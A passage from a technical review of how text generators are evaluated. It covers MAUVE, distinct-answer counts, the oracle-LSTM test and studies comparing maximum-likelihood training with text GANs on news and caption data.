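The most widely used attempt to put both sides into one score is MAUVE. Pillutla and colleagues started from reverse KL, for realism, and forward KL, for coverage. Either can be infinite, because common sampling methods never draw the least likely words. MAUVE therefore compares both distributions with a mixture, $r_\lambda=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q$, where $p$ is real text and $q$ is generated text. Each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve:

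$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert r_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert r_\lambda)}\big)$$

The constant $c$, normally 5, only sets the scale. At $\lambda=1/2$, the mixture is the average $m$ from the Jensen-Shannon divergence. MAUVE is the area under the curve, and it equals 1 when the two distributions are identical.

Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so the program uses a sample of several thousand real and generated texts. It computes their embeddings with GPT-2 Large, groups the texts into 500 clusters by similarity, and compares how many real and generated texts fall into each cluster.

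Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on GPT-2's continuations of web text. The score was 0.02 when the model always chose the most probable word, which produces repetitive text, and 0.88 when it sampled from its full distribution. It was 0.94 with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable words, up to a set total probability. Raters also preferred nucleus sampling to full sampling. A measure based on generative perplexity wrongly ranked the repetitive text above full sampling. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human judgements of how human-like the text was, compared with 0.81 for generative perplexity and 0.60 for Self-BLEU.

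With eight combinations, a few changes in their order account for those differences. The raters also compared two continuations at a time, so their judgements support MAUVE as a measure of realism but provide little evidence about coverage.

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, found that MAUVE works because of its clusters rather than its divergence curve. Reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed on the same clusters, agreed with human judgements slightly better than MAUVE. The clusters also approximate the real distributions poorly, because the calculation ignores any difference between texts in the same cluster.

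Pimentel and colleagues deleted every "a", "an" and "the" from human-written articles, and the result still had a better MAUVE score than text by GPT-2 XL. Cutting the articles to a third of their length hurt the score more than removing those words. Shuffling all the words lowered it drastically, so MAUVE's clusters do reflect some grammar and coherence. But a developer who optimised for MAUVE could probably raise the score without improving the text.

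A single score also cannot distinguish missing variety from unwanted variety. Le Bronnec and colleagues used news articles about world affairs and sport as the reference, and compared them with one set containing only world affairs and another that added business and science. MAUVE was almost the same for both sets. They proposed two scores instead, precision and recall, using embeddings of 4,000 real and 4,000 generated texts. Around each text they draw a ball that reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside the balls around real texts, and recall is the share of real texts that fall inside the balls around generated ones.

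These scores distinguish the two news sets, but recall doesn't measure proportions. A caption model that cut one type of caption from 20% of its output to 1% would still write about 40 of them in 4,000, probably enough for the type to count as covered. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a follow-up by MAUVE's developers, reports that as the nucleus size changed, nearest-neighbour precision was best with full sampling and recall was best with a restricted nucleus, the reverse of what earlier work had found.

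### Counting distinct answers

Researchers now mostly study large models that answer prompts, so they sample several answers to the same prompt and count the different ones. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) use 1,100 prompts with many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". They treat two answers as equivalent if a user who had seen one would gain nothing from the other. Overlap measures such as BLEU agreed poorly with human judgments of equivalence, so they trained a classifier on 1,000 labeled pairs. A model's distinct score is the number of non-equivalent answers in ten samples.

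Zhang and colleagues also report a utility score, which includes quality:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{1-0.8}{1-0.8^{10}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}0.8^{\,i-1}u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, or zero if an earlier answer was equivalent. The factor 0.8 is the assumed chance that the user asks for another answer. Ten different answers of quality 8 score 8, while ten copies of one such answer score 1.8. Utility and the number of distinct answers can rank models differently. The smallest Llama model in the comparison gave the most distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten, but its utility was 2.81, compared with 4.63 for a Gemma model with 5.66 distinct answers.

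The classifier's labels matched human labels on 79% of held-out pairs. The program compares each new answer with one from every group found so far, so a new kind of answer has several chances of a false match, and the count of groups may be too low for a very varied model. The quality scores come from another network trained to predict human preferences, so any errors in its predictions carry over to the scores.

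Another popular measure, the Vendi score, needs no classifier. It uses the similarity between every pair of answers to calculate an effective number of different answers. For ten answers, the score ranges from 1 if all are the same to 10 if they have nothing in common. The score depends on the similarity measure. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found the same ordering of settings with two embedding models, but it compared only five.

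Wrong answers can also inflate the Vendi score. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) found that incorrect answers supplied much of the variety in the output of base models, which have had no post-training. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns that errors can inflate measures of variety in general. Many studies therefore report several measures together. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses Self-BLEU for wording, a language model's ratings for quality and the distinct score for meaning. *Beyond One Output* (2026) points out that, even then, a single score hides how the answers differ.

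Counts of distinct answers measure variety, which is not quite the same as coverage. A model could give ten different riddles and still leave out a kind that half of all people would choose. A direct test would compare how often the model gives each answer with how often people do, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) notes that the human frequencies are hard to obtain for open-ended questions.

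## Experiments in which the true distribution is known

Researchers don't know how often people would write each possible caption, but they can calculate the exact probability of every text in a language they invent. Yu and colleagues built a test using an invented language for SeqGAN, and researchers reported scores on it for several later text GANs.

### A random network as the true language

The invented language comes from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older, recurrent type of language model. Yu and colleagues set its parameters at random and never trained it. This network, the oracle, has a vocabulary of 5,000 meaningless tokens. It wrote 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as training data. Each competing model learned from these and then generated 100,000 sequences of its own, which received the score

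$$\text{oracle score}=-\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log p(x)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the oracle's distribution, $q$ is the model's and $T$ is the length, so the score is the oracle's average loss per token on text the model generates. MLE instead averages the model's loss over real text. Yu and colleagues argued for reversing this by analogy with a human judge, who reads generated text and asks how likely a person would be to write it.

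| Source of the sequences | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.31 |
| MLE, as Caccia and colleagues trained it | 9.40 |
| MLE, as Yu and colleagues trained it | 9.04 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 6.91 |
| The oracle itself | 5.75 |
| MLE at temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| MLE at temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

LeakGAN, from *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (2017), passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator during generation. The inverse-reinforcement-learning system, from *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2018), learns a reward for every token and gives the generator a bonus for varied output.

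Until 2018 these scores looked like steady progress for adversarial training. Yu and colleagues reported that SeqGAN's lead over MLE was statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁶). Their test compared the sequences the models had generated, so it doesn't show whether the lead would hold with another training run or another random oracle. Not all of LeakGAN's lead came from adversarial training. Its more complex generator was already ahead during MLE pretraining, and its developers sampled at a lower temperature than they used in training.

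The results on 40-token sequences give little support to exposure bias as the explanation. If the GANs won by avoiding compounding errors, their lead over MLE should grow with sequence length. LeakGAN's lead did grow, from 2.0 to 3.2, but SeqGAN's shrank from 0.30 to 0.10 and RankGAN's from 0.79 to 0.45.

### How an MLE model beat the true language

Caccia and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature of an ordinary MLE model. At a temperature of 0.4, the model scored 5.50 (lower is better), which beat every published text GAN. At 0.001, its score improved to 4.58, even though it generated the same sequence every time.

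Both scores are also better than the 5.75 of the oracle's own samples. Nothing can match the true language more closely than the true language does, so the oracle score must measure something else. It splits in the same way as generative perplexity:

$$\text{oracle score}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)+H(q)}{T}$$

The oracle's own samples have zero divergence, so their score of 5.75 per token is all entropy. The model that repeats one sequence has zero entropy, so its score of 4.58 per token is all divergence, or about 92 over a 20-token sequence. A model can therefore get a better score by generating less varied sequences.

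Li, Lan and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* that subtracting the model's entropy from the oracle score gives a proper measure of fit. The result is the reverse KL divergence, which is zero only when the model matches the true distribution.

### Adding held-out likelihood

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, February 2018), a platform for comparing text generators, added the reverse test, which measures the generator's loss on new sequences drawn from the oracle. This held-out loss equals the forward KL divergence plus the oracle's entropy, both per token, so it rises steeply when a model drops part of the language. TextGAN, which trains its generator to match the discriminator's internal features on real text, had the best oracle score but, during pretraining, the worst held-out loss.

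Lu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *CoT*, reported both measures for several systems:

| Model | Oracle score | Final held-out loss | Best held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 9.08 | 8.97 | 7.60 |
| SeqGAN | 8.68 | 10.10 | Reached during MLE pretraining |
| MaliGAN | 8.73 | 10.07 | Reached during MLE pretraining |
| RankGAN | 8.37 | 11.19 | Reached during MLE pretraining |
| CoT | 8.19 | 8.03 | 7.54 |

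MaliGAN, by Che and colleagues, uses the density ratio as its reward. For all three GANs, adversarial training improved the oracle score but never improved on the held-out loss from pretraining. By the end of training, their held-out loss was worse than 8.52 (log 5,000), the loss of a model that gives each of the 5,000 tokens the same probability.

The MLE model also ended up worse than uniform guessing, because it overfitted. The training data contain 200,000 tokens, about 40 for each word in the vocabulary, and the oracle is very unpredictable. Its entropy of 5.75 is equivalent to choosing among about 314 equally likely tokens at every step. Stopping training at the right time avoids most of the damage.

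CoT stands for cooperative training. It replaces the discriminator with a second language model, the mediator, and alternates between two steps:

1. Train the mediator by MLE on a mixture of real sequences and the generator's sequences in equal parts. Its distribution approaches the average of the two, $m=\frac12(p+q)$.
2. Sample prefixes from the generator and, after each one, move the generator's next-token probabilities towards the mediator's.

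Training aims to minimize the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as in the original GAN, but the two networks are not trained against each other. The second step compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which gives a much less noisy signal than a single score for a sampled sequence. To get this signal, Lu and colleagues drop the noisiest part of the exact gradient. CoT needs no pretraining, and one pass through the data took about three times as long as with MLE, compared with about fifty times for SeqGAN.

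Caccia and colleagues then ran a temperature sweep with the oracle score on one axis and held-out loss on the other. They built their own text GAN from the best ideas in earlier ones and tried 300 combinations of settings, six times as many as for MLE. Their GAN outperformed the official versions of SeqGAN and LeakGAN, but MLE beat all three along the whole curve. As in the tests by Semeniuta and colleagues, the best version of the GAN stayed close to the MLE model it started from. CoT did about as well as MLE.

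In *Improving Maximum Likelihood Training for Text Generation with Density Ratio Estimation*, Song, Miao and colleagues (2020) repeated the sweep and reported each model's lowest sum of the two losses at any temperature. MLE reached 16.28, CoT 16.32, SeqGAN 18.44 and LeakGAN 19.45. Adjusting the temperature was enough to remove the lead that CoT had in the figures from Lu and colleagues, which did not include a sweep. In those figures, CoT's best sum was 16.22 and MLE's was 17.10.

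Song and colleagues' own method reached 15.98. It adds the generator's samples to the training data, weights each sequence by an estimate of how much more likely it is in the real data than in the mixture, and then trains by MLE. Adding the samples without weights did not improve on plain MLE. A network that compares real with generated text can therefore help a little in this test, at least when it is used to reweight examples for MLE instead of to supply a reward.

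The sum of the two losses is a convenient summary, but it favours models that are slightly too predictable. Li, Lan and colleagues proved that the best trade-offs between oracle score and entropy come from raising the true probabilities to a power and rescaling them. For the three caption types that people write 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, squaring and rescaling gives 44%, 44% and 11%. The two losses for this distribution add up to 2.081, which is lower than the 2.110 for the true distribution. Differences as small as the one between MLE and CoT therefore mean little, but the GANs' deficits of more than 2 are too large to explain this way.

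### A replication with a symmetric distance

Held-out loss is open to the same objection as perplexity, that it favours MLE. Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019), in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, raised it themselves and chose a measure that treats the two distributions alike, the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$B(p,q)=-\log\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}$$

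The sum is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no sequence in common. An artificial language makes it possible to estimate the distance from samples, since both probabilities are known for every sequence. Montahaei and colleagues trained on 50,000 sequences, five times as many as Yu and colleagues. The two losses below are their totals divided by the 20 tokens in a sequence:

| Model | Oracle score | Held-out loss | Bhattacharyya distance |
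|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 8.35 | 7.10 | 7.1 |
| MaliGAN | 8.40 | 7.31 | 8.5 |
| SeqGAN | 8.16 | 7.77 | 10.1 |
| RankGAN | 8.34 | 8.02 | 12.1 |

SeqGAN has the best oracle score and RankGAN narrowly beats MLE on it, but both are much further than MLE from the true language. MLE also did better when Montahaei and colleagues varied the temperature and plotted the oracle score against entropy, which together give reverse KL. MLE's advantage therefore does not depend on a measure it was trained to minimise.

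Even so, MLE did badly in absolute terms. A distance of 7.1 means the sum in the formula is below 0.001. The estimate is rough because a few rare sequences can dominate an average of such ratios, but no model in the test came close to learning the language.

### Ten outcomes and one bell curve

A generator in the oracle test is usually an LSTM much like the oracle, so in principle it could match the language exactly, but limited data and imperfect training hold it back. In 2025, alongside their work on distilling GPT-5-Chat, Chi and colleagues ran a small test in which the student could not match the teacher even with unlimited data. The teacher is a distribution over ten outcomes, numbered 0 to 9, with several peaks. The student is a single bell curve, so it can have only one peak, and it learns only from the teacher's samples.

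Chi and colleagues trained one student by MLE, and it spread its probability over all ten outcomes. They trained another adversarially, using a discriminator and a policy gradient, and it concentrated on peaks it could reach.

A made-up example shows how maximum likelihood can lead a student to produce outputs its teacher never would. Suppose the teacher picks 2 and 7 30% of the time each, and 1, 3, 6 and 8 10% of the time each. The student is a bell curve over ten outcomes. This is a log-linear model with two features, the outcome and its square, so maximum likelihood makes it match the teacher's mean and variance. The mean is 4.5, halfway between the peaks, so the student's most likely outcomes are 4 and 5, at about 13% each, and the teacher never picks either. In all, 38% of the student's outputs are outcomes the teacher never picks. A narrow curve centred on 2 would avoid nearly all of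 these errors, but it would miss the half of the teacher's output that lies around 7.

Chi and colleagues consider the second kind of error better for distillation, and their toy test agrees with the theory of mode-seeking objectives. But they show the result only as a picture and don't measure how much either student lost, and a two-parameter bell curve exaggerates how badly a large network would fit. The test also doesn't show which error users would prefer.

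### What an artificial language leaves out

The main benefit of a known distribution is that researchers can distinguish errors that are hard to tell apart in real text. With real text, a sentence unlike anything in the test set might be original or wrong, and a network can only estimate which. The known distribution gives the sentence's exact probability. It also provides unlimited new test data, on which a model that has memorised its training set does badly.

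These tests favour MLE in one respect, because the oracle generates text from left to right and draws each token from a softmax, as the generator does. Theory suggests that errors need not compound when a model can represent its source. Human text does not come from a small LSTM, so MLE's lead in the oracle test is weak evidence about exposure bias in ordinary language.

The tests give adversarial training little to learn from, because the oracle's sequences have no grammar, facts or topics. Their patterns come from random numbers, so there may be no simple sign of a mistake for a discriminator to detect.

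The oracle score also rates more probable text as better, but in real language more probable text is often not better. For example, GPT-2 repeated itself when it always chose the most probable word. A human judge would notice such repetition within a single passage, but the oracle's probabilities do not penalise it.

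## Comparisons on real text without prompts

Results on the oracle's artificial language may not carry over to English. From 2018 onwards, researchers also compared the two training methods on real sentences. In these tests the model generates text without a prompt, starting from only a start-of-sentence marker. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so each comparison depends on the measures used and on how carefully the researchers tuned each model.

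### Equal tuning on 600,000 sentences

Papers on text GANs usually reported BLEU scores from the best run. Semeniuta and colleagues objected that GANs are very sensitive to their settings and random starting points, and in 2018 they tuned and retrained every model by the same procedure. They trained on 600,000 distinct sentences from a dataset built for research on logical inference, mostly short descriptions such as a man playing the accordion. All but one of the generators were one-layer LSTMs. For each model, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, chose the best by Fréchet distance, and retrained that version seven times. Raters scored 200 sentences from each model for grammar and clarity, with three raters per sentence.

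| Model | Human rating (1 to 5) | Language-model score (lower is better) | Reverse score (lower is better) | Distinct four-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 3.37 | 28.7 | 80.3 | 43,500 |
| SeqGAN-reinforce (one score per sentence) | 3.49 | 27.1 | 94.6 | 34,900 |
| SeqGAN-step (a score at every token) | 3.27 | 37.5 | 80.7 | 56,200 |
| SeqGAN-rollouts (scored completions) | 2.78 | 61.7 | 106.6 | 38,200 |
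| GAN with smooth blends of words | 1.40 | 221 | 2,273 | 35,000 |

Raters gave real sentences 4.27, well above even the best models. SeqGAN-reinforce came closest, with a slightly higher human rating and a slightly better language-model score than MLE, but its reverse score was clearly worse. Both poor sentences and missing variety raise the reverse score. Since the GAN's sentences were no worse than MLE's on the other two measures, most of the rise probably comes from lost variety. The GAN also produced a fifth fewer distinct four-token sequences than MLE.

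The evidence for lost coverage is much stronger than the evidence for added realism. The GAN led in human ratings by 0.12, but its rating had a standard deviation of 0.22. The gap in reverse scores was 14.3, with standard deviations below 2.

SeqGAN-step matched MLE on the reverse score, 80.7 against 80.3. It produced many more distinct four-token sequences, but its sentences were considerably less predictable to a language model trained on real text, and its human rating was slightly lower. SeqGAN-step may simply have produced more varied and more error-prone text, as an MLE model does at a higher temperature.

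SeqGAN-rollouts had a higher BLEU-4 score than MLE (0.213 against 0.204), though raters scored it more than half a point lower. The researchers found no benefit from giving the generator access to the discriminator's internal state, the idea behind LeakGAN. They suggested that LeakGAN's published results may have come from its more elaborate reinforcement learning.

Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that no GAN was convincingly better than the MLE model, and that the MLE model was not convincingly better than SeqGAN-reinforce.

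The study did not compare the models at several temperatures, so the GAN's small gain in realism may be no larger than the gain from slightly lowering the MLE model's temperature.

### Lowering the temperature on news text

Caccia and colleagues tested this on EMNLP 2017 News, which most papers on text GANs used. It contains about 270,000 news sentences of up to about 50 words. Their GAN started from SeqGAN and added options from later systems. These options gave the generator access to the discriminator's internal features, gave it a score for every token, rewarded varied output, or alternated adversarial updates with MLE updates. The MLE model ran on the same code. As in the oracle test, the GAN got 300 trials and the MLE model got 50.

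They also compared MLE with published results for other GANs, using figures from a paper by the developers of SeqGAN and LeakGAN. This was generous to the GANs, since most of the official programs were prone to extreme mode collapse when Caccia and colleagues ran them. BLEU-5 is better when higher and Self-BLEU-5 when lower:

| Source of the sentences | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
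| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| MLE at temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

LeakGAN had the best BLEU-5 of the GANs, but MLE at a temperature of 0.8 beat it on both BLEU-5 and Self-BLEU. The same was true for sequences of two, three and four words. TextGAN's Self-BLEU of 0.96 means it wrote almost the same sentence every time.

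SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN produced more varied sentences than MLE at this temperature, so the table alone doesn't show which model is better. In the temperature sweep, MLE had the better trade-off over the whole range, on both the BLEU scores and the two language-model scores. It also beat CoT and FM-GAN, a text GAN that does not use reinforcement learning. MLE still beat the researchers' own GAN when they replaced the temperature sweep with other ways of making samples more predictable.

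On a set of image captions, MLE and LeakGAN had identical BLEU scores, but MLE's Self-BLEU-5 was 0.38 and LeakGAN's was 0.51. The training captions scored 0.42, so only LeakGAN's captions were more repetitive than the real ones.

LeakGAN and MLE both had a higher BLEU-5 on news than the training data, because they used common phrases more often than journalists do. This means MLE offers a better trade-off between common phrasing and repetition. The language-model scores agree with the BLEU scores and depend less on short phrases, which makes the finding more convincing.

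MLE beat every GAN tested on news, where the texts are long. If exposure bias were the main cause of poor samples, MLE should have done worst there, so Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias matters less than the difficulties of adversarial training.

This is a valid comparison of the two methods, since adversarial training hurt the GANs more than any exposure bias hurt the MLE model. But it does not measure exposure bias, since a GAN could remove the bias and still lose because its training was noisy. The sentences were also short. Arora and colleagues later found that errors compounded noticeably over texts of up to 512 tokens, about ten times as long.

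A low temperature may also hide exposure bias. *Improving Text Generation with Student-Forcing Optimal Transport* (2020) argues that an MLE model at a low temperature uses only high-probability words and so avoids the risky ones that start a run of errors. The paper's method, which reduces exposure bias without a GAN, produced better sentences than MLE at higher temperatures, and human judges preferred it on news to both MLE and LeakGAN. If the paper's argument is right, the temperature sweep correctly identifies the better system for a user but underestimates how much exposure bias limits MLE when the output has to be varied.

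### A text GAN without a likelihood stage

Most of these GANs were MLE models with some extra adversarial training, so the results show whether the extra training helped, but not what adversarial training can do by itself. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with ScratchGAN, which starts from random parameters. They trained it on the news sentences and on WikiText-103, a collection of nearly four million Wikipedia sentences of 7 to 100 words. Their MLE models were also LSTMs. Both kinds of generator used layers of 512 units on news, but on Wikipedia the MLE model's layers had 3,000 units and ScratchGAN's had 256.

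On both corpora, ScratchGAN's sentences had a slightly smaller Fréchet distance from real text than MLE's. On news, its trade-off between BLEU and Self-BLEU was much closer to MLE's than those of earlier GANs. By the language-model scores, MLE's sentences were more varied. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues concluded that ScratchGAN gives up some word-to-word correctness for sentences that are slightly more coherent as a whole.

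ScratchGAN's lead on the Fréchet distance may be due to how the researchers selected the models. They kept the ScratchGAN version with the smallest Fréchet distance on validation data but chose the MLE model by its perplexity. Each model did best on the measure used to select it. An MLE model also chosen by Fréchet distance might have closed the gap.

A later comparison found no such lead. Kim, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Training of GANs in Continuous and Discrete Spaces for Text Generation*, trained both models five times on each of three corpora:

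| Corpus | MLE, Fréchet distance | ScratchGAN, Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Short inference sentences | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Image captions | 0.245 | 0.259 |

Raters also gave the two models the same average score on news, 3.157 out of 5. ScratchGAN scored a little lower than the MLE model on BLEU-5 (0.172 against 0.182) and backward BLEU-5 (0.176 against 0.189). Backward BLEU scores real sentences against the generated ones, so a lower value suggests that the model misses some of the phrases people use. Both models sampled at a single temperature. On this evidence, ScratchGAN came very close to a small MLE model without training on likelihood, but it was not better.

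### Why the perplexities are so far apart

The two models differ far more in perplexity. On held-out news, ScratchGAN's perplexity was 154 and MLE's was 42, compared with 5,725 for random guessing. ScratchGAN's loss was therefore 1.3 nats higher per word, or 35 nats higher over a news sentence of average length (27 words), so the MLE model typically gave such a sentence a probability about $10^{15}$ times higher.

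The MLE model was trained to minimise this measure, which gives it an advantage, because it learned to keep some probability on every word that might come next. ScratchGAN's training gave it no signal about the kinds of sentences it never generated.

Perplexity measures coverage even for ScratchGAN, which trained only on prefixes it generated itself and must now predict each word after a real prefix. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives exactly the probability that the generator would write the whole sentence by itself. A generator that gives real sentences a very low probability will therefore almost never write them, however it was trained.

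However, a high perplexity doesn't show what a model is missing. ScratchGAN could get the same perplexity by being somewhat worse than MLE on every word, or by matching MLE on four words out of five and giving the fifth a probability about 660 times lower. In the second case, it would be far too confident that certain words cannot occur, and a higher temperature can correct some of that overconfidence. But the language-model scores, computed over a range of temperatures, also showed less variety in ScratchGAN's sentences, so overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation.

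Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) had already used a similar measure on other GANs in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*. Some text GANs output only a chosen symbol, not a probability for each one. For these, the researchers gave the generator a real prefix, sampled the next symbol 2,000 times, and used each symbol's share of the samples as its probability. They modeled Wikipedia text one character at a time, using only the 26 letters and the space. They measured the loss in bits per character (base 2), where uniform guessing scores 4.75.

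SeqGAN scored 1.85 after its MLE pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training, and its score kept getting worse as that training continued. The increase of 0.14 bits per character makes 100 characters of real text about 16,000 times less probable under the model. The samples also looked slightly worse, so in this case the loss of coverage brought no visible gain in realism. A recurrent GAN without pretraining scored about 3.31, and its longer samples included strings of repeated letters.

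The best language models of the time scored between 1.19 and 1.40, and Tevet and colleagues stressed how far behind the GANs were. Most of that gap does not come from adversarial training, since SeqGAN's generator already scored 1.85 before that training began. Comparing the same network before and after adversarial training is more informative than comparing GANs with the best language models.

### New sentences and copied phrases

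ScratchGAN's sentences shared fewer long runs of words with the training data than MLE's sentences or held-out news did, which suggests that ScratchGAN was not simply copying. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also looked up the training sentences most similar to four random samples. These were on related subjects, such as the Republican primaries or Britain's place in the EU, but had different wording and meaning.

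Sharing fewer phrases than real news does is not an advantage, though. Journalists constantly reuse phrases such as "at a news conference on Monday", so two independent sets of news articles share many long runs of words. A generator that reproduces fewer of them than a held-out article does is probably missing some of the fixed phrases of news writing. The samples support this reading, with one ending "our families are coming from a friend of a family", a phrase that is original but not one a journalist would use.

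MLE models also write things that are not in their training data. Caccia and colleagues found "post Brexit strategy" in a sentence from their MLE model, though the phrase never occurs in the training set. Another sentence described a leak that came from a Freedom of Information request, a combination also absent from the training data. Both sentences are fluent, but the second makes little sense because information that an agency releases on request is not a leak. So neither training method confines a model to its references. The methods differ in how often their new sentences are good, but none of these studies had people rate the new sentences separately.

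### Tuning, sentence length and biased measures

Poor tuning can't easily explain why GANs did no better than MLE. Semeniuta and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tuning trials, and Caccia and colleagues gave the GAN six times as many. But a search covers only the options the researchers thought of. ScratchGAN's biggest improvement came from much larger batches, which make the policy gradient less noisy. Semeniuta and colleagues acknowledged that their search may have missed a GAN that behaves well.

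The later *TaylorGAN* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made better use of each sample by using the discriminator's gradient to estimate how it would score every sentence that differs from the sampled one by a single word. If the generator writes "A dog beaches a frisbee", an ordinary policy gradient uses only that sentence's low score. The estimate can also indicate that "catches" in place of "beaches" would have scored higher. It is accurate only for words that the network represents similarly to the original word, so the method gives less weight to words with more distant representations.

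Lin and colleagues trained TaylorGAN without an MLE stage on batches of 64 sentences, one eighth of the batch size that worked best for ScratchGAN on news. Its reward is $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, which corresponds to reverse KL and penalises missed modes only lightly, so they added a bonus for spreading probability over more words. TaylorGAN did better than earlier GANs on several measures. On news, its curve in the temperature sweep came close to MLE's but did not pass it.

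The small networks are a more serious limitation. The choice of objective matters most when a model cannot fit the data, so one-layer LSTMs should exaggerate the differences between MLE and adversarial training. They may also have been too weak as discriminators to give the generator useful feedback. The sentences were too short for exposure bias to build up much, so these tests could not show the main advantage that developers expected from GANs.

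Some of the measures may also favour MLE. For example, ScratchGAN's reverse score used an LSTM of the same design as the best MLE model on news.

Montahaei and colleagues, who regard likelihood as unfair to GANs, compared models on real text with a measure they call MS-Jaccard, which uses no language model. It takes the average number of times each run of words occurs per sentence in real and in generated text, adds up the smaller of the two values for all runs, and divides the result by the sum of the larger ones. The score is 1 if the frequencies are identical and falls if the model invents or omits phrases.

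They trained SeqGAN, MaliGAN, RankGAN and an MLE model on captions, news and the opening sentences of film reviews. RankGAN's results on captions illustrate the difference between the measures:

| Measure on captions, runs of up to five words | Training data | MLE | RankGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (higher is better) | 0.454 | 0.334 | 0.376 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.268 | 0.402 |
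| MS-Jaccard (higher is better) | 0.306 | 0.210 | 0.147 |

RankGAN scored better than MLE on BLEU, but it repeated some phrases too often and left out others. MS-Jaccard accounts for both problems and ranks MLE well ahead. MLE was also best on the other two corpora, and the order of the models mostly agreed with a temperature sweep. The researchers used a public platform's default settings for all the models, so better tuning might have helped the GANs. Even so, the result shows that MLE's advantage over these early GANs does not depend on measures that use a language model.

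Some papers continued to compare models at a single temperature. *Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* (2023) reports that LeakGAN and three newer GANs beat MLE on every BLEU score, but most of the GANs were less varied than MLE. The paper's own GAN had even higher BLEU scores and was about as varied as MLE on news. Lowering the temperature also raises BLEU and reduces variety, so adversarial training may only have made the output of most of the older GANs more predictable. The new GAN's results are harder to explain this way because it kept its variety, but a full temperature sweep would be a better test of its lead.

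Kim and colleagues' ConcreteGAN raises the same question. It first learns to compress real sentences into lists of numbers and reconstruct them, which is a form of likelihood training. One discriminator then judges the lists and another judges the finished sentences. Raters gave its news sentences an average of 3.337, compared with 3.157 for MLE. Its BLEU-5 was also much higher (0.257 against 0.182). But its backward BLEU for word pairs was lower (0.806 against 0.842), which suggests it used a narrower range of word combinations. The comparison did not include an MLE model at a lower temperature, which might also have received higher ratings.

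### Larger, pretrained generators

By 2020 researchers could start from networks pretrained on large amounts of general text. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) used T5-small, which has 60 million parameters, as both generator and discriminator. They trained it by MLE on the news sentences and then adversarially. With ordinary sampling, the GAN was worse than MLE along the whole curve of BLEU against Self-BLEU, as in earlier studies.

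They traced the problem to the discriminator's training samples. At a temperature of 1, a text of 20 words almost always includes at least one very unlikely word. A discriminator trained on such texts becomes good at spotting these words but not at judging the generator's more typical output. In a test on news summaries, the discriminator gave human summaries an average probability of 0.79 of being human, and gave 0.76 to summaries that the generator had written by always choosing its most probable word. As a reward, these scores barely distinguish the model's most typical output from human writing.

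Scialom and colleagues therefore sampled at a low temperature during adversarial training and trained the discriminator on those samples. To correct for the lower temperature, they multiplied each sample's reward by its probability under the generator, divided by its probability at the low temperature. For a fixed discriminator, this makes the average update the same as with ordinary sampling, so the benefit must come from less noisy updates and from a discriminator that concentrates on likely sentences.

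With a sampling temperature of 0.3, the GAN beat MLE along the whole curve, as did a version that sampled mostly from the most probable words. Scialom and colleagues believed this was the first time a GAN had beaten MLE on this task. The result is a real exception to the earlier findings, because the comparison used complete curves and both models started from the same pretrained network. Its main weakness is that they reported only BLEU and Self-BLEU for unprompted text, and a 5-gram model that writes nonsense gets almost perfect scores on these measures. No human ratings or language-model scores confirm the lead on news.

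The same researchers found signs of exposure bias with a different test. They trained one discriminator on text that the generator had written freely, and another on text in which the generator always continued a real prefix, so that its own errors could not build up. The first discriminator became more accurate than the second as the texts got longer, which one would expect if errors accumulate. But the second was also fairly accurate, so the generator's text differed from human text for other reasons too.

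*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) used a larger generator, the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and a discriminator of similar size, both pretrained on general text. The discriminator compares a real sentence with a generated one and estimates which is more realistic. At the start of adversarial training, 30% of the sentences the generator learns from are real ones with a fixed reward, and this share falls over time. Wu and colleagues note that this is similar to mixing in some MLE training.

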